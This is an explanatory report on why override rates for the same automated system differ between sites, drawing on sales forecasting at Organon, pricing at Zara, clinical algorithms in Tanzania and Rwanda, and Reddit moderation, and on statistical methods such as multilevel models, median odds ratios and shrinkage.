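# How Human Oversight of the Same AI System Differs Between Sites

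## What it means for several sites to review one system

Many organizations run one automated system centrally and let people in each branch, hospital or country decide what to do with its output. At the pharmaceutical company Organon, for example, a statistical program at the Dutch head office forecast sales every month, and managers in thirty-five countries could keep or change each number, as Franses and Legerstee describe in *What drives the relevance and quality of experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts?* (2007). Fashion chains have similar arrangements for prices, clinics for diagnoses, and online forums for comments that automatic filters remove. Different people at each site check the same, or nearly the same, program, and they may differ a good deal in how often they change its output and why.

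A reviewer is the person with authority to accept or override a system's output. An override is a decision to reject, change or reverse that output. When the output is a number, such as a forecast, the change is also called an adjustment. The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that reviewers override, and the remaining share is called adherence or acceptance.

A site is an office, hospital, country team or online community whose reviewers work on the system's output for that place, even if they are based elsewhere. At the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, one manager per country set clearance prices with the help of pricing software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca explain in *Believing in Analytics* (2023) that the managers for countries where Zara owned the shops made their decisions at headquarters in Spain, while franchise companies made theirs separately. Each country is still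 a separate site, but managers who share a building can pick up one another's attitude to the software, so their sites are less independent of each other than the franchises are.

Overriding is only one part of human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They distinguish correcting single outputs in real time, which includes overriding, from slower work such as retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted or enforcing a regulation.

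### From the system's output to the log entry

For one medicine in one country, the program produces a forecast. A manager sees the forecast, has some degree of authority over it, and makes a decision, and a log records the result. Sites can differ at every step, including the first, before any reviewer has acted.

Organon's program updated its model each month with the latest sales figures and computed forecasts for up to twenty-four months ahead. Each country's forecasts used that country's own sales history, so the same program could be accurate in one country and inaccurate in another. In a clinic, the reviewer also affects the output by entering the data. ePOCT+ is a set of diagnostic rules for sick children that health workers in Tanzania and Rwanda used on tablets. *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers* describes the routine in Rwanda, where the worker examines the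 child and enters measurements and symptoms, the algorithm proposes diagnoses, and the worker accepts or rejects them. If the staff of one clinic measure height carelessly, they will probably see more malnutrition diagnoses that look wrong to them and reject more, so their override rate would reflect their measuring as much as their judgment.

The system's design partly determines what reviewers see. Organon's managers saw the program's number before they settled on their own. Zara's managers received a recommended price and a revenue forecast, along with the older weekly reports on sales, stock and the date stock would run out. Reviewers also see things that aren't on the screen, such as the child in the room or a competitor's shop window, and these vary by site even when the screen is the same.

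Reviewers' authority also varies. Gaube and colleagues point out that a person can intervene only if they can recognize that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. Organon's managers had ample control because they could replace the number outright, though they had to report their final figure to the head office. Other reviewers have less control. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a health-technology company's proposal for learning from clinicians' overrides, gives the example of a clinic whose rules require a cardiologist's approval before anyone starts certain heart drugs. When the system recommends starting one of these drugs, a clinician there cannot accept the recommendation without that approval, so the log may show an override that the clinician did not choose to make.

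Reviewers usually accept, modify or reject a system's output, and they can make the same choice for very different reasons. Singh and colleagues imagine three clinicians who receive the same recommendation to start a heart-failure drug. The first checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. The second doesn't disagree with the advice but refers the patient to a cardiologist, having never started anyone on this drug without help. The third accepts because she accepts 95% of all recommendations. A log of only their decisions would record two agreements and one disagreement, although only the first clinician had weighed the advice. If one hospital employed mostly clinicians like the second and another mostly clinicians like the third, their override rates would differ widely, and neither rate would be much evidence of whether the system was right.

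Logs seldom contain enough information to settle such questions. Organon's database held the program's forecast, the manager's forecast and the eventual sales, but Franses and Legerstee had no specific information on the local knowledge behind a manager's change. The moderation logs that Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, collected from 24 communities on the discussion site Reddit contained interpretable reasons for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a company's draft standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, note that organizations may save a human edit only as final text, and that a reviewer who declines to decide can look the same as one who ran out of time. They propose recording the difference between the original and edited versions, along with the reason for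 the change. In a comparison between sites, a site that keeps only final versions will appear to have no overrides.

### Forecasts, diagnoses and removed comments

Override rates from different fields do not measure the same thing, so comparing them does not show which reviewers trust their system most.

*Managing Sales Forecasters* (de Bruijn and Franses, 2012) cites an analysis of the Organon data in which managers changed about 90% of more than 30,000 forecasts. With a rate that high, the size and direction of the changes are more informative than the number of overrides, which counts a 1% correction and a doubling equally. The changed numbers may also not all have come from reviews. The paper cites a survey of forty-two forecasters, of whom only twenty used the system's forecast as an input to their own. The others had in effect made a separate forecast, so the difference between their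 figure and the system's only looks like a correction.

The rejection rate depends on whether the analyst counts diagnoses or consultations, because a child may receive several proposed diagnoses in one visit. *Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children*, a study of ePOCT+ in Rwanda and Tanzania, reports both rates. After the developers revised the algorithm, Rwandan health workers rejected 27.1% of the diagnoses it proposed for children aged two months and over, and 53.9% of the consultations included at least one rejection. Some rejections also reflected confusion about a label rather than clinical disagreement. Health workers in Tanzania rejected "Suspected malaria" 134 times out of 140. The developers concluded that workers often misunderstood the label, and renamed it "Malaria test not available".

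On Reddit, a bot's decision takes effect before anyone reviews it. The bot removes a comment because it contains a listed word, and a human moderator may restore it later. If no one looks, the removal stands and the log contains no override, just as if a moderator had looked and agreed. Organon's managers had to report a final figure, so a lack of response could not be mistaken for agreement in the same way. In an example from Alipour and colleagues, a bot removed a comment, one moderator restored it, and another moderator removed it again. Someone who counts every action will find an override here, but someone who compares only the bot's decision with the final state will not.

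For these reasons, the safest comparisons are between sites that review the same kind of output from the same system and define an override the same way. Comparisons across fields can still help identify the kinds of causes to consider, but their percentages are less useful.

### Where differences can come from

At least five things could make one site override the system more than another does. Both ePOCT+ examples below come from the same study of Tanzania and Rwanda.

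- Local setup of the system: the developers of ePOCT+ dropped diagnoses such as "HIV unlikely", which health workers often rejected, from the Tanzanian version and kept them in the Rwandan one.
- Authority and obligation to use it: Zara required managers in its own-store countries to use the pricing software, though they could override it, and left franchise companies free to set prices as they wished.
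- Case mix, meaning the kinds of cases a site receives, including how hard they are and how often the system gets them wrong: among children aged two months and over, 61.4% came with a fever in Tanzania and 42.0% in Rwanda.
- Reviewers' habits: Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (an SKU is a single stocked product), found that a forecaster's own earlier adjustments weighed about three times as much in predicting the next one as the model's past errors did.
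- Incentives and feedback: Organon tied part of its managers' bonuses to the success of their forecasts, and Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, found that forecasters in twenty-one countries stayed closer to the statistical forecast after feedback and training.

Sites tend to differ in several of these ways at once. Tanzania and Rwanda differed in the children who came to the clinics and, later, in the version of the algorithm. After the revisions, all the Rwandan consultations took place in health centers, while about two thirds of the Tanzanian ones took place in smaller dispensaries. *Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children* also points to clinicians' autonomy, their training and the way each country introduced the tool. A gap between two national acceptance rates cannot by itself show which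 of these factors mattered.

### Two opposite worries

When sites override the same system differently, the obvious worry is unequal treatment. If the system proposes the same diagnosis for two children with the same symptoms, but one clinic routinely rejects it and another accepts it, each child's care depends on which clinic they visit. The same is true when one forum restores a comment that another leaves deleted, at least if both claim to apply the same rule. This is a problem for an organization that promises its customers or patients one standard, even if every reviewer acts in good faith.

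Less overriding would not necessarily mean fairer treatment. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared algorithm-assisted decisions by staff with an estimate of what the algorithm would have decided alone. Human oversight reduced racial, ethnic, gender and socioeconomic disparities in investigations. This result counts against the assumption that human discretion is the source of the inequality, but it concerns groups of families and does not show whether staff in different offices would treat the same family alike.

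The other worry is that sites may override the system too uniformly. Companies let local staff override it largely because they may have information that the system lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* gives the same reason for the practice in retail. De Bruijn and Franses mention new tax laws and foreseeable institutional changes, which a model built on past sales cannot anticipate. Such events affect some countries and not others. If every country office changed its forecasts equally often and by equal amounts, one would suspect that the managers were following a routine or an instruction from above instead of using their local knowledge.

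In an invented example, two clinics each receive 1,000 outputs from the same system. The system is wrong 50 times at the first clinic and 200 times at the second, and reviewers at both override 100 outputs, or 10%. The first clinic must have overridden at least 50 correct outputs, and the second must have let at least 100 wrong ones through. Perfect reviewers would have overridden 5% of outputs at the first clinic and 20% at the second. Telling good oversight from bad requires the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers override) and the false override rate (the share of correct outputs that they override). Calculating either rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and most organizations' logs do not contain that information.

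### How far the evidence reaches

Most of the field evidence on differences between sites comes from statistical forecasting models, pricing software and tools that follow fixed rules, such as ePOCT+ and Reddit's word filters. Alipour and colleagues left out everything after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to avoid shifts in moderation that language models might have caused. Applying these findings to newer AI systems is therefore an inference, but it seems reasonable where the system still gives a person one output at a time, since incentives, habits and local rules would presumably still matter.

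Evidence on how oversight differs between sites is weaker for systems that hold conversations or carry out long tasks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the usual models of human oversight assume a person receives the output of a classifier. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before a person looks, which makes it unclear what counts as one output or what total to use when calculating the override rate. Early research on such systems has mostly been done away from working sites. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), twenty experienced primary care physicians edited the results of simulated consultations, some conducted by an AI system and some by clinicians, and decided whether a message should go to the patient. A study of this kind can show how individual physicians handle the task, but not whether two hospitals,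 each with its own workload and rules, would come to handle it differently.

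## How differences in overriding between sites are measured

A site's override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs. It is quick to calculate, but ranking sites by it will often mislead, because the rate depends on the outputs that reviewers receive as well as on what they do with them.

### What goes into an override rate

Reviewers override some outputs that are wrong and some that are correct. Let e be the system's error rate at a site, s the catch rate and f the false override rate. Then:

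override rate = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Here e·s is the share of all outputs that were wrong and overridden, and (1 − e)·f is the share that were correct and overridden. The table applies the formula to three invented sites.

| Site | System's error rate (e) | Catch rate (s) | False override rate (f) | Override rate | Errors let through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 5% | 8.8% | 10 |
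| B | 15% | 80% | 5% | 16.3% | 30 |
| C | 15% | 40% | 3% | 8.6% | 90 |

Site A's override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, or 8.8%. Reviewers at site B behave the same way, but their override rate is almost twice as high because the system is wrong three times as often. A manager who saw only the override rates might conclude that staff at B distrust the system. The manager would not notice a problem at site C, where reviewers miss 60% of the errors but the override rate is nearly the same as A's.

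Knowing the system's error rate at C would not by itself reveal the problem. With an error rate of 15% and an override rate of 8.6%, the catch rate could be anywhere from zero, if reviewers overrode only correct outputs, to 57%, if they overrode only wrong ones.

By the formula, each extra percentage point of system error raises the override rate by s − f points, which is 0.75 for the reviewers at A and B. Reviewers who override at random have equal catch and false override rates, so their override rate doesn't change with the system's error rate.

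Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory uses the catch rate and the false override rate to measure separately how well people tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how much evidence they need before they override. The usual measure of the first is d′, the difference between the two rates after each is converted to a score on the normal curve. Its value is about 2.5 at A and B and 1.6 at C. Reviewers at C also need more evidence before they override. Their low catch rate is therefore partly due to poor detection, which a better interface or more time per case might improve, and partly due to reluctance to override, which may have more to do with authority or incentives.

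### Why the share of justified overrides is not enough

Hospital researchers often ask experts to judge whether each override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies of medication alerts, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The experts agreed well with one another, so their judgments seem dependable.

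The appropriate share also depends on how often the system is wrong, so it is not a reliable score for reviewers. In the invented example, 46% of the overrides at site A and 74% of those at site B are justified, although the reviewers behave identically. Site C's share is 70%, far higher than A's, but the measure leaves out the system errors that reviewers accepted, and accepting errors is site C's weakness.

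Groups with similar override rates can differ in how often their overrides are correct. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, senior residents rejected the recommendation in 16% of cases and junior residents in 20%. The senior residents' final diagnosis was correct in 14 of their 30 rejections, and the junior residents' in 8 of 48. These numbers are small, but the two groups would have looked similar in a log of acceptances. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for rejection, the time spent on each review and qualitative case reviews.

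### The choice of total and the mix of cases

The choice of denominator can change which group ranks higher. *The Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2015) covers prescribers at primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals, where every clinic used the same alert rules. Staff physicians overrode 49% of the alerts they received and doctors in training 45%. Relative to the number of prescriptions written, however, doctors in training had the higher figure, at 0.70 against 0.39. Dividing by prescriptions is reasonable for studying how often patients are exposed to an overridden warning, but a comparison of how reviewers respond should divide only by the number of outputs that someone had a chance to override.

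Case mix can matter far more than this. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed one alert across many hospital departments. The alert warned prescribers that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Emergency departments overrode 3 of 75 alerts (4%), and rheumatology overrode 64 of 112 (57%). Differences between their patients could explain most of this 53-point gap. Prescribers overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only about 4% of the others. Rheumatologists presumably see many patients who have used these drugs for years, and an override may just mean continuing a treatment that the patient tolerates.

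### A model of the override decision

Analysts usually fit a multilevel logistic model to separate reviewers' behavior from case mix and chance. The data have three levels, with cases grouped by reviewer and reviewers grouped by site. The model uses the odds of an override, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25. Effects are added on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the resulting probabilities between zero and one.

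If p is the probability that a reviewer overrides a particular output, then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u + v

The x terms describe the case, such as the patient's age, the type of warning or the system's own confidence, and each β is the effect of one x term. The term u is the effect of the site. It is positive where reviewers override more than expected from the case mix, and negative where they override less. The term v is the effect of the individual reviewer, compared with colleagues at the same site. Analysts usually assume that u and v are normally distributed around zero. The variance of u across sites, written σ², is the between-site variance, and estimating it is the main purpose of the analysis.

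Researchers generally build the model in stages. *Hospital and regional variations in intensive care unit admission* started with only a separate baseline for each hospital, then added patient characteristics, then hospital characteristics. In a study of overriding, a fall in σ² when the analyst adds case characteristics would suggest that sites differed partly because their cases did. If σ² falls again when the analyst adds each site's rules or staffing, those may explain some of the remaining difference between sites.

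Adjusting for case mix doesn't always reduce the variance between sites. *Variation in plasma calcium analysis in primary care in Sweden* (Dalemo, Hjerpe and colleagues, 2010) used a three-level model to study which patients received a blood calcium test. Like an override, this is a yes-or-no decision by an individual professional. Adding the patients' sex, earlier tests and a risk score based on age, diagnoses and drugs raised the variance between health centers from 0.28 to 0.32 and between physicians from 0.49 to 0.59. Some of this rise is probably an artifact. A logistic model fixes the variance among individual cases, so adding strong case-level predictors increases the estimated variances at the higher levels. Even so, case mix did not explain why the centers differed.

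Analysts can adjust only for the case features that someone recorded. Aoyama, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects*, warn that an analyst who omits relevant patient factors may attribute to a hospital's practice a difference that is really due to its sicker patients. This problem is harder to solve in studies of overriding, because the most important feature of a case is whether the system got it wrong, and logs rarely record that. Age or diagnosis can serve only as a proxy for it. Careless data entry by reviewers will also distort the recorded case mix. Experiments that give every reviewer the same case avoid these difficulties.

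### Two ways to express the between-site variance

A variance of log odds means little to most people, so researchers convert it. The intraclass correlation is the fraction of total variation in override decisions that lies between groups. For a model with cases and sites only, the formula is:

intraclass correlation = σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

The number 3.29 is π²/3, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. It comes from treating each case as having a hidden tendency to provoke an override, with the reviewer overriding once this tendency passes a threshold. Among cases at one site, the tendency is assumed to vary according to a logistic distribution. With σ² = 0.5, the intraclass correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 3.29), or 0.13.

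The median odds ratio describes the same variance as a comparison between two sites. Pick two sites at random, take the same kind of case at both, and divide the higher odds of an override by the lower. The median of this ratio over all possible pairs is:

median odds ratio = exp(0.6745 · √(2σ²))

The difference between two independent site effects has variance 2σ², and its median size is 0.6745 standard deviations. Exponentiating this median converts it from a difference in log odds to the median odds ratio. If σ² = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 1 and the median odds ratio is about 1.96. A median odds ratio of 1 would mean that sites don't differ at all.

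The ratio of 1.96 compares odds, so it does not mean that one site overrides almost twice as often as the other. If the site that overrides less does so in 10% of cases of a certain kind, the other does so in about 18%, and if the first figure is 50%, the second is about 66%.

The intraclass correlation and the median odds ratio can give very different impressions of the same data. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* (Adam, Twabi and Manda, 2021) analyzed whether children in Malawi had anemia and estimated a variance of 0.455 between communities. It described the resulting intraclass correlation of 0.122 as low and the median odds ratio of 1.898 as a sign of large unexplained differences. These descriptions are consistent because an intraclass correlation compares the differences between sites with all the variation among cases, which is nearly always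 large when the outcome is a yes or no, while a median odds ratio compares sites only with each other. The median odds ratio is usually more useful for judging how much a customer's treatment depends on the branch, preferably with a few predicted override rates beside it. However, estimating it accurately requires many sites. In the paper's simulations, the estimates were less accurate with fifty or fewer groups, and many organizations have fewer sites than that.

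### Small sites and shrinkage

Small sites tend to fill the top and bottom of a ranking of sites by override rate, even when every site has the same true rate. Suppose that rate is 10%, and fifty sites have reviewed only twenty outputs each. By chance alone, about six of the fifty will show no overrides, and about seven will show a rate of 20% or more. A site that has reviewed 2,000 outputs will almost always show a rate between 8.5% and 11.5%. In the study of the painkiller alert, acute care overrode 3 of 29 alerts, or 10%, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 4% to 26%.

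Some researchers deal with this by leaving out anyone with little data. Cho and colleagues excluded the 438 of 1,718 prescribers who had received fewer than twenty alerts. The results then don't cover the people or places left out, and a prescriber with twenty-one alerts still counts as much as one with a thousand.

A multilevel model keeps the small sites and moves their estimates toward the overall average, by an amount that depends on how little data they have. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In a simplified version that uses rates instead of log odds, the estimate for a site is:

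estimate = w × (site's own rate) + (1 − w) × (average rate)

The weight w is the between-site variance divided by the sum of the between-site variance and the variance due to chance at that site. Suppose the average override rate is 10% and true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A site that overrode 4 of 20 outputs has a weight of about 0.36, and its estimate falls from 20% to 13.6%. A site that overrode 400 of 2,000 has a weight of 0.98, and its estimate falls only to 19.8%. Both sites have the same raw rate, but the evidence that the larger site is unusual is much stronger.

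Shrinkage reduces false alarms but hides some real problems. If a tiny clinic really does reject half of the system's proposals, its estimate may stay close to the average for months. The method also assumes that the average is a sensible guess for a site with little data, which may be wrong if the small sites are all of one kind, such as rural clinics or new franchises. An analyst can improve the guess by adding the type of site to the model, so that a rural clinic's estimate moves toward the average for rural clinics. An organization looking for dangerous sites should treat an estimate near the average as a sign of thin data, unless the site is large.

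### When a site is only one or two people

Individual reviewers differ in how readily they override, regardless of site. These differences roughly average out at a site with forty reviewers, but the override rate at a site with one reviewer reflects that person's habits.

If reviewers share the work equally and the analyst ignores differences between them, the apparent between-site variance is approximately the true between-site variance plus the between-reviewer variance divided by the number of reviewers per site. For example, an organization's sites might have no effect, while its reviewers vary with a variance of 0.5. With twenty reviewers per site, the apparent between-site variance is 0.025 and the median odds ratio is 1.16, which hardly matters. With two reviewers per site, the figures are 0.25 and 1.61. With one, they are 0.5 and 1.96, and the organization may conclude that it has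 a problem with local culture when the differences come only from individual reviewers.

Including the reviewer term v in the model solves this if enough sites have several reviewers. The Swedish study by Dalemo and colleagues included 457 physicians in 24 health centers. Before adjustment for patients, the median odds ratio was 1.95 between physicians and 1.65 between centers, so it mattered more which doctor a patient saw than which center they attended. With three levels, the intraclass correlation for sites is the site variance divided by the sum of all three variances, as in *Multilevel determinants of illness since birth among infants aged 5–9 weeks*, a study of infants, mothers and communities in Ethiopia. For the Swedish centers this gives 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.49 + 3.29), or about 7%, and for the physicians about 12%.

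No model can separate the reviewer's effect from the site's when each site has a single reviewer who works nowhere else, as with Zara's country managers. If a manager moves to another country, or a substitute covers for a few months, the analyst can at least see whether the override rate changes with the reviewer or with the site.

The distinction affects how an organization should respond. If the variation lies mostly between people, retraining a whole site because its average is high would waste the time of most of its staff. If it lies between sites, replacing or coaching an individual will change little, since anyone in the job will face the same rules and pressures.

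### How far prescribers differ in overriding warnings

Beeler and colleagues (2015) used random-effects models, the family that includes the multilevel model, to estimate how much of the variation in overriding electronic prescribing warnings lay between providers. They analyzed 157,482 responses from 1,717 outpatient providers. The software logged each response as it happened. They made estimates for all warnings together and for each of six types: drug allergies, interactions between drugs, duplicate drugs, doses or drugs unsuitable for a patient's kidneys, drugs unsuitable for a patient's age, and cheaper or preferred substitutes.

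Differences between providers accounted for only 11% of the total variability, but override rates still varied widely. The average was 45.2%, and the estimated range covering 95% of providers ran from 13.7% to 76.7%. Patients whose doctors are at opposite ends of that range get very different use out of the same warning system. The range is symmetrical around the average, which suggests that the researchers modeled the rates directly and not their log odds. The 11% should therefore not be used in the formulas above to calculate a median odds ratio.

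How much providers differed in overriding depended considerably on the type of warning. Differences between providers made up 25.4% of the variability for warnings about age and 24.2% for those about kidney function, and providers overrode about 70% of both types on average. Earlier work had found that overrides of these two types were also the most often clinically inappropriate. This is evidence against the idea that providers differ because each applies sound knowledge of their own patients. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on a pattern across only six types of warning, and patients with poor kidney function are not spread evenly among providers.

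Some providers seemed to dismiss the warnings almost automatically. Of the 238 who received at least ten warnings about age, 64 (27%) overrode 90% or more, and 13 (5%) overrode every one. For kidney function, 36 of 92 (39%) overrode 90% or more, and 9 (10%) overrode every one. Chance inflates these counts somewhat. A provider with a true override rate of 70% who received exactly ten warnings would override at least nine of them about 15% of the time, and all ten about 3% of the time. The observed shares are larger than that, and providers with more than ten warnings would reach such rates by chance less often. So some providers very likely do override warnings habitually, but fewer than these counts include.

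The study compares providers, so its figures do not measure differences between clinics. Part of the 11% could reflect such differences if colleagues at the same clinic influence one another or see similar patients.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Two sites with the same override rate may still disagree about nearly every case. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction.

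Level noise is a difference between people's averages, such as when one reviewer rejects twenty of a hundred diagnoses and another rejects five of the same hundred. The model's site and reviewer terms, u and v, measure differences of this kind.

Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two reviewers might each reject ten of the hundred diagnoses, but one rejects mostly suspected malaria and the other mostly malnutrition. A comparison of their override rates would show no difference. An analyst can detect part of the pattern noise by letting the effect of a case feature vary from person to person. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) did this for people who rated scientific papers, using a model that gave each judge their own overall severity and their own weights for different characteristics of a paper. For overriding,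 the equivalent would be to let the β for malaria differ by reviewer or by site.

Occasion noise is variation in how one person judges the same case at different times. A reviewer might accept a forecast on a quiet Monday but change an identical one on Friday, when tired and short of time. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Ordinary logs almost never show occasion noise because a reviewer seldom sees the same case twice, and the model treats the inconsistency as part of the variation among cases.

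*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer radiotherapy, gives the relation between them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. Suppose managers all adjust the same set of sales forecasts, and their adjustments have level noise of 6 percentage points and pattern noise of 8. System noise is then 10 points, because the squares add (36 + 64 = 100). If head office persuaded every manager to make the same average adjustment, level noise would disappear and the managers' override statistics would look consistent, but system noise would fall only to 8 points.

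The formula assumes that everyone judges the same cases and that their judgments should agree. These assumptions fail when sites handle different cases or when their reviewers know different things about them. Some of what looks like pattern noise in the logs may then be the local judgment that the organization employs those reviewers to exercise. Measuring the noise itself requires sending the same reference cases to every site, and measuring occasion noise requires sending them to the same reviewers twice.

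## Country offices adjusting a head office's sales forecasts

The Organon records run from October 2004 to October 2006 and cover medicines in seven product categories. Each month the head office's program fitted several standard statistical models to each product's latest sales and chose one based on its recent performance. The managers, who worked in countries including the United States, China, Peru and Algeria, knew that the program used only past sales. Franses and Legerstee analyzed the forecasts for one and six months ahead. They chose six months because the company planned its supply chain around that horizon.

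Researchers in Rotterdam have written about a dozen papers on these records. Most cover 35 to 37 countries, with slightly different sets of products and months. They all describe one company, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### What λ measures

Instead of counting overrides, Franses and Legerstee measured how far a manager's forecast moved when the program's forecast moved, using a regression:

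manager's forecast = μ + λ × program's forecast + ε

Here μ is a constant and ε is the part the rest of the equation doesn't explain. Suppose the program's forecast for a medicine rises from 1,000 packs to 1,200. On average, a manager with λ = 1 raises her own forecast by 200, and a manager with λ = 0.4 raises it by 80. A manager with λ = 0 doesn't respond to the program's changes, and one with a negative λ moves her forecast in the opposite direction. If λ is above 1, she changes her forecast by more than the program does. The researchers therefore interpret λ as trust in the program, which is greatest at λ = 1 and falls as λ moves away from 1 in either direction. A manager who trusts the program in this sense can still change its numbers a lot, since someone who adds 500 packs every month has a λ of exactly 1.

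The value of λ can mislead in two ways. If a manager never looks at the program's forecast but works from the same sales history, the two forecasts will rise and fall together and λ will be high. Another manager may generally trust the program but often see that it has given too much weight to an odd month, and correct the forecast. Her λ will be well below 1 even though she is using the program sensibly.

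Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, tried to correct for such problems. They modeled 7,250 series, each covering one product in one country at one forecast horizon. To isolate the program's influence, they used its most recent known error, which should affect the program's forecast but not the manager's own additions. In about 37% of the series, managers probably followed the program one for one. In the others, they overreacted to it about as often as they underreacted, and they seldom ignored it altogether.

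This suggests much more reliance on the program than the simple regression does, which gives an average λ of about 0.4. Managers' own additions ran opposite to the program's forecast in almost 90% of the series, and an ordinary regression underestimates λ when that happens, which may explain much of the difference. However, the correction is shaky because it assumes that the program's latest error doesn't affect the manager's additions, and in about 42% of the series the two had a correlation of more than 0.3, positive or negative. The result is also hard to reconcile with the survey in which about half the forecasters ignored the system's forecast. It seems safer to treat λ as describing how closely a manager's numbers track the program's than as measuring what the manager thinks of the program.

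### The spread between offices

Franses and Legerstee averaged their measures across the products in each category, separately for each country. This gave 171 country-category pairs for forecasts one month ahead.

| Measure, one month ahead | Lowest pair | Median pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | −1.0 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Average adjustment, relative to the program's forecast | 0.14 | 0.79 | 24.3 |
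| Share of adjustments that were upward | 44% | 95% | 100% |
| Share of variation in adjustments that past data could predict | 12% | 50% | 99% |

The mean λ was 0.40 one month ahead and 0.32 six months ahead. (The text of the paper attaches these two means to the wrong horizons, but its table has them this way round.)

The adjustment figures make managers' changes look larger than they were, because the researchers subtracted only λ times the program's forecast from the manager's forecast and counted the remainder as the manager's contribution. If a manager's λ were 0.4 and she left a forecast of 1,000 packs unchanged, she would count as having contributed 600 packs, an upward adjustment of 60%. This method probably also explains why 95% of adjustments in the median pair were upward. According to de Bruijn and Franses's summary of the 37-country analysis of the same company, managers raised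 the program's forecast in only 54% of cases.

*What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts relative to model* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) reports how far managers' forecasts differed from the program's. The average difference was about 27% in the median pair, and ranged from about 1% to about 2,500% across pairs. To see whether the pairs formed groups, Franses and Legerstee fitted overlapping bell curves to the logarithms of these differences. About 85% of the pairs belonged to a group with a typical difference of 25%, and about 14% to a group with a typical difference of 90%. The remaining 1% were outliers. Most offices therefore departed from the program by broadly similar amounts, while a minority departed much further.

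Even these figures probably exaggerate how much the offices differed. No product had more than twenty-five months of data, and some pairs contained only one product, while the largest contained thirty-two. The most extreme values therefore probably come from the smallest pairs, and shrinkage would have moved those values toward the average.

The pairs also mix differences between countries with differences between medicines. Two pairs may differ because one category sells steadily and the other doesn't, even if the same manager handles both. Franses and Legerstee numbered the countries instead of naming them, so readers cannot check whether the outlying offices served small or unstable markets, and they did not estimate a between-country variance. Legerstee and colleagues came closest to doing so when they included a separate effect for each country alongside product category, sales volume,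 volatility and forecast horizon. The country effects were often statistically significant, which is reasonable evidence that offices differed even when they handled similar products, but the paper does not report how large the effects were.

### Whether the adjustments helped

A manager can know something useful and still make the forecast worse. Suppose the program forecasts 1,000 packs, the manager expects a busy month and raises it to 1,500, and actual sales are 1,100. The manager was right that sales would exceed the program's forecast but increased the error from 100 packs to 400. Franses and Legerstee tested separately for useful knowledge and for accuracy.

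For the first test, they regressed actual sales on both the program's forecast and the manager's contribution:

actual sales = α + β × program's forecast + γ × manager's contribution + error

If γ is positive, sales tended to be higher when the manager's contribution was higher, after allowing for the program's forecast. For forecasts one month ahead, γ was significantly positive in 85 of the 171 pairs and significantly negative in 12. The other 74 showed no clear effect. Managers in about half the pairs therefore seem to have had useful information that the program's forecasts lacked.

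The managers did worse on the accuracy test. The researchers compared the two forecasts by root mean squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily. One month ahead, the average difference was −9.8 and the median was −2.2, with a range from −121 to 48. The table's label implies that negative numbers favor the managers, but the paper's text treats them as a sign that managers did worse. A later article on the same company, *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010), supports the text, concluding that managers' forecasts were at best as good as the program's and more often worse. The adjustments thus reduced accuracy slightly for the typical pair and greatly for a few.

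An earlier version of that analysis, *Does experts' adjustment to model-based forecasts contribute to forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2007), reported a milder result: the forecasts were on average about equally good with or without the managers' adjustments. Both versions attribute the problem to managers giving their own contribution too much weight. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that the problem extended to longer forecasts. Managers were less accurate than the program at every horizon, with the smallest loss at the most distant ones, and they overweighted their own contribution most at the horizon that mattered most to them.

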